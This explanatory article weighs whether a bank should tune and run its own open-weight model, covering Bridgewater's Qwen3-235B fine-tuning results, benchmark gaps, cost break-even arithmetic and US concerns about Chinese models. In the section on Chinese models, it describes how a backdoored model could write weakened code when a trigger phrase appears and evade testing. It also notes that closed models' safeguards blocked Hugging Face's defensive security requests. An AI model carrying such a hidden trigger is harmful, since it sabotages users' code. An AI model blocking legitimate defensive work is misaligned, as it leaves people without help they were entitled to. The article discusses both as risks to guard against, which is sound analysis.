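Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed with the investors only about 50% of the time when given a plain statement of each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions, asking the models to sort articles into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market launch, for example, is financial news, but it won't interest someone who bets on whole economies. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and software that automatically improves prompts raised it no further. The best closed model was GPT 5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's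 *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*. It reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors wanted before they would trust it.

To train their own model, the researchers needed documents with the right answers attached. They first bought labels from contractors who weren't experts, and many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every label would have cost too much, so they found a shortcut:

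1. They trained a model on the contractors' labels.
2. They had it label the same documents again.
3. Where it disagreed with a contractor, they sent the document to Bridgewater's experts, because either the case was hard or the label was wrong.
4. They trained on the corrected labels and kept other documents aside for the final test.

A bank could check its loan officers' corrections the same way. But the shortcut can miss a mistake that people make consistently, because the model learns the same mistake and its output matches theirs.

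The researchers then tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights. They started with a standard form of reinforcement learning and then made three changes. They drew each batch of examples from a single task and had the six tasks take turns. They limited how strongly any one example could push the model. And they penalised the model for drifting away from a "teacher", using

reward = score − β × average(ln p(student) − ln p(teacher))

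Here p is the probability each model gives to the tokens in the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher only if its accuracy on a separate check was the highest so far.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, plain prompts | about 50% | about 500 |
| Best closed model, expert prompts | 78.2% | 218 |
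| Qwen3-235B before tuning | 44.8% | 552 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 265 |
| Qwen3-235B, full recipe | 84.7% | 153 |

The finished model made 65 fewer mistakes per 1,000 judgements than GPT 5.5, a reduction of about 30%. It also cost about one-fourteenth as much to run.

But Qwen trained with standard reinforcement learning made more mistakes than GPT 5.5 with a good prompt. Removing any one of the researchers' three changes from the finished recipe lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%, also below GPT 5.5. A bank with merely competent engineers could spend months on training and end up with a worse model than the one it already rents.

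### Whether a bank would get the same result

Bridgewater reported on six tasks at one firm and evaluated its own work. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, which the paper praises several times. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's version of the paper, claims that the tuned model beat "all frontier models", while the Thinking Machines version correctly limits the claim to the frontier models the researchers tested.

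The paper's text doesn't give the number of documents in the final test. With 1,000 documents, the sampling error in the gap between the two models would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of 6.5 points would be convincing. With 200 documents, the error would be almost 4 points, and the gap could be partly due to chance.

Closed models have also improved since June. OpenAI alone has moved from GPT 5.5 to the GPT-6 series. The gains on these tasks may be small, because the researchers found that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. A model can get much better at science without getting better at judging which articles Bridgewater's investors will find uninteresting. Open models have improved too, and the researchers chose Qwen3-235B because academics had studied its tuning closely, not because it was the strongest available.

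A more basic problem is that the experiment compared a tuned open model with closed models that had only been prompted. Bridgewater would probably have gained some of the same advantage by tuning a closed model on the same labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a company's expert judgement is worth training on, but weaker evidence that the company has to own the weights. Bridgewater also trained on Tinker to avoid managing AI chips, so it relied on another company's machines, as a customer of a closed provider does.

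### Three months behind, or ten

Most businesses would start with an open model without tuning it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a closed model on public sale had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models as of 3 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337 on an index of general ability, compared with 368 for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

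A lag of three months measures time, not how much more work the better model can do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests with harder ones in October, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Both kinds of model do well on easy tests, which hides the difference.

At that point Moonshot hadn't released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models a business could download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which cut the gap with Opus 5.5 on that index from 26 points to 12. The gap between open and closed models can therefore change a great deal in a week.

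Mistral's flagship, Large 4, does less well. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* reports that the company released the model's weights on 29 October, the date of Nolan (2026). Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding and reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67%, higher than every closed model that Artificial Analysis measured, but its weights were not yet public. Moonshot released them six days after Large 4 came out, which ended Mistral's lead among open models on that test. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to three other open models, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

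The French technology site Frandroid put Mistral's Large 4 between 8 and 10.5 months behind American closed models, and found that 11 of the 13 open models ahead of it were Chinese. HeadTopics' *Mistral AI : Le retard sur l'IA américaine confirmé*, which summarises the analysis, reports that Mensch describes the gap as "a few months".

Mistral's newest release, from 30 November, is Clipstral, a much smaller model with 1.24 billion weights that finds images and videos matching a description. Clubic's *Mistral ouvre Clipstral, une IA capable de retrouver photos et vidéos* reports that companies can run it on their own machines under the Apache 2.0 licence, but have to build the search software around it. An insurer could use it to search photographs of damaged cars without sending them outside the company, a task that doesn't require a model as capable as Claude.

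### Long tasks

Open models are far behind closed ones on some tasks that require many steps without human help. In an Artificial Analysis test where agents carry out scientific research at the command line, the best closed model completed 63% of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%, and the best model with published weights at the time completed 13%. The gap was slightly wider on a set of very hard exam questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of agents.

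Small differences in reliability grow over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *r*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability

rⁿ

If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time, compared with only 36% for a model at 98%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures overstate how often they fail. Still, a model that seems almost as good in short tests can fail much more often on long tasks.

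Tuning also helps with realistic office work. Mercor (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by experts and raised its success rate from 16% to 27%, though the model still failed almost three times out of four. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has an interest in the result.

Many businesses don't need the best model for most of their work. The research firm RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough to be useful. It sets that bar at the leading closed models of November 2025 and thinks open models reached it between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. Open models have probably long been good enough to write our loan officer's credit summaries.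 A bank that wants an agent to investigate a suspected fraud for six hours should still test a closed model first.

### Coinbase's bill

Coinbase is the best-known company to have reported savings from open models. On 26 June 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, listed five ways it was keeping costs down. West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* quotes The Information's report that Coinbase had cut its AI spending "nearly in half" while using more tokens.

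If token use rose by, say, a quarter while spending halved, the average cost of a token fell by 60%. But that fall was not all due to open models. Making them the default was only one of the five measures, and Armstrong said "We're experimenting with defaulting to open weight models", as quoted in EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. Coinbase also got much better at reusing earlier work from its cache, which would have saved money with closed models too.

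Armstrong expects to save more, predicting in Sourcery's *Inside Coinbase's System Update* that 80% of the work could soon go to models that are 99% cheaper. If every task cost the same, that would cut the bill by 79%. But hard tasks use more tokens. If the hardest fifth of the work accounts for half the spending, moving the rest saves only about 50%.

A business can also save a lot by switching to a cheaper closed model. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. Before buying servers, a bank should find out whether a cheaper closed model would meet its needs.

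### A break-even sum for a bank

Owning a model replaces a bill that rises with use by a large fixed cost and a small running cost. The two options cost the same when

monthly tokens = fixed monthly cost / (closed price − own running cost)

The figures below are assumptions, and a real bank should replace them with its own:

- **Closed price:** €7 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. This is a round figure for the example, not a quotation from any provider.
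- **Own running cost:** €0.50 per million tokens, one-fourteenth of the closed price. This borrows Bridgewater's ratio and assumes that the bank's work suits a small, tuned model equally well.
- **Machines:** €20,000 a month for two servers, so that one can fail.
- **Engineers:** €37,500 a month for three people.
- **Experts' time:** €7,500 a month for checking labels and writing tests.
- **Quality:** both models make the same number of mistakes.

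The fixed cost is €65,000 a month and each million tokens saves €6.50, so owning is cheaper than using the closed model above 10 billion tokens a month. The closed model would cost €70,000 at that volume. Bridgewater's ratio probably already includes some of the machine cost, in which case the true break-even point is a little lower.

| Change to the assumptions | Tokens a month needed to break even |
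|---|---|
| None | 10 billion |
| The bank rents an open model from a host and needs no servers | 6.9 billion |
| The bank has to hire two more engineers | 13.8 billion |
| A closed model at an eighth of the price would do the job | 173 billion |

A credit summary uses perhaps 5,000 tokens, including the file, the instruction and the answer. The bank would need two million summaries a month to reach 10 billion tokens, far more than most banks could use. Coding agents use tokens much faster. At the average Claude Code bill of $13 per developer per day, a company would need about 270 developers to spend €70,000 a month, treating a dollar as a euro. It would also need an open model that could code as well for a fourteenth of the price, which Bridgewater's experiment doesn't establish.

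The machines also have to stay busy. Ten billion tokens a month is about 3,900 a second if the work is spread evenly over day and night. If it all arrived in office hours, the rate would be about 16,000 a second, and two servers might not be enough.

Avoiding mistakes can save much more money than cutting token costs. Suppose each wrong judgement costs the bank €10 of someone's time. If tuning prevents 65 mistakes per 1,000 judgements, as it did at Bridgewater, the bank saves €650. Lower running costs save only €32.50 on the same 1,000 judgements, at 5,000 tokens each. With both savings included, owning would pay for itself above about 95,000 judgements a month instead of two million.

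If the open model instead made 65 more mistakes per 1,000, the bank would lose €650 to save €32.50, and owning it would not pay off at any volume. For work like this, the bank should consider accuracy first and token prices second.

These calculations leave out the value of keeping the client's accounts private, which may justify owning a model at much lower volumes. They also assume a small model. @IT reports that Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5 and is too big for most companies to run themselves. A bank that needs the strongest open model will probably pay more than a fourteenth of the closed price.

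### Patches, tests and people

A closed provider's engineers fix security holes in the software that runs its models. A bank that runs its own model has to fix them itself, and quickly, because an attacker who gets into the model's server can read every prompt.

Companies also need to check the model files, because some formats can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens the file. The food delivery company DoorDash allows only safe formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also treats everything its models write or propose to do as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Companies should take most of these precautions with closed models too.

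Running an open model can also help with security. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, it first tried closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. @IT reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM for its defence instead.

Testing takes more of the experts' time than the bank might expect, because loan officers have to repeat much of it when lending rules change or a better model comes out. Their time is expensive, and few of them want to spend it labeling documents.

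Mistral sells help with all of this. Its chief commercial officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, argues that a company needs deployment tools and engineers as well as a clever model, and that Chinese models often come without them (UA.News, *Mistral opens Singapore headquarters for Asia-Pacific*). Her company sells these services, but Bridgewater's experience supports her claim that businesses need skilled people. A small firm without such people would probably do better to rent an open model from a host or keep using a closed one.

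### Who already uses open models

Open models have already overtaken closed ones in American token requests on the OpenRouter gateway. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of those requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of businesses' tokens there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

Many of OpenRouter's customers use it to find low prices, so they are easier for open models to attract. Ramp's figure of 6.1% suggests that open models are much less common among businesses overall. Neither source counts companies that run models on their own servers, so the true share is unknown.

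Counting tokens also overstates how much spending has moved to open models. If open models handle 60% of tokens at a tenth of the closed price, they receive only 13% of the spending. This is how they could be so popular on gateways while Anthropic still received most of the spending on Vercel's.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses open models in more than 30 internal tools, UA.News reports. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These are frequent, fairly narrow jobs, much like credit summaries and Bridgewater's document sorting.

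### Chinese models on American servers

Airbnb described this work to two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned in a report published on 20 November 2026 that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI.

In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare open-weight models with the cheap telecoms equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use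 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want the government to support an American alternative and to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The warning combines two worries that a business should consider separately, one of which is data exposure. A bank that uses DeepSeek's own API sends its clients' account data to a Chinese company, but it can avoid this by running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' view that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. For data exposure, an open Chinese model on the bank's own machines is safer than an American closed model that stores prompts for 30 days.

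The other worry is the model's origin. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then to write code with a hidden weakness. Ordinary tests would probably miss this. If the phrase appeared in one prompt in 100,000, a bank that ran 10,000 test prompts would have less than a 10% chance of triggering the behavior. A model might also slant its answers on subjects that matter to the Chinese government, which would be a bigger problem for a newspaper than for a bank.

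Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about these risks and points out that any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. He is right that the possibility of a backdoor is not evidence that one exists, but a bank has more reason to look for one if the model's developer answers to a government with a motive to plant it. The bank can limit the damage by having people review the model's code and by blocking the model's server from the internet, since an agent with web access could leak data.

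The chairmen also cite attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That is a good reason to worry about powerful open models in general, but refusing to use DeepSeek themselves would not have made those banks any safer.

Politics may be the most immediate risk for a business that chooses a Chinese model. In July the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using them. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Microsoft and Mistral, had signed a letter against restricting open models, @IT reports. In October the government published an order banning DeepSeek from civilian federal systems. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according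 to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. The licences are also getting stricter. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, though it offers a small one under a permissive licence.

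A business that wants to avoid these risks has more choice than when the chairmen wrote. They complained that no American open model could compete on price and performance, but Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Ergo is only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's figures. Mistral advertises that it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe, though it doesn't publish the training data. Bridgewater's experiment used Alibaba's Qwen, so the best evidence for Mensch's remedy comes from a Chinese model. A bank that would rather not use a Chinese model could repeat the experiment with Ergo or Large 4 before buying any servers.
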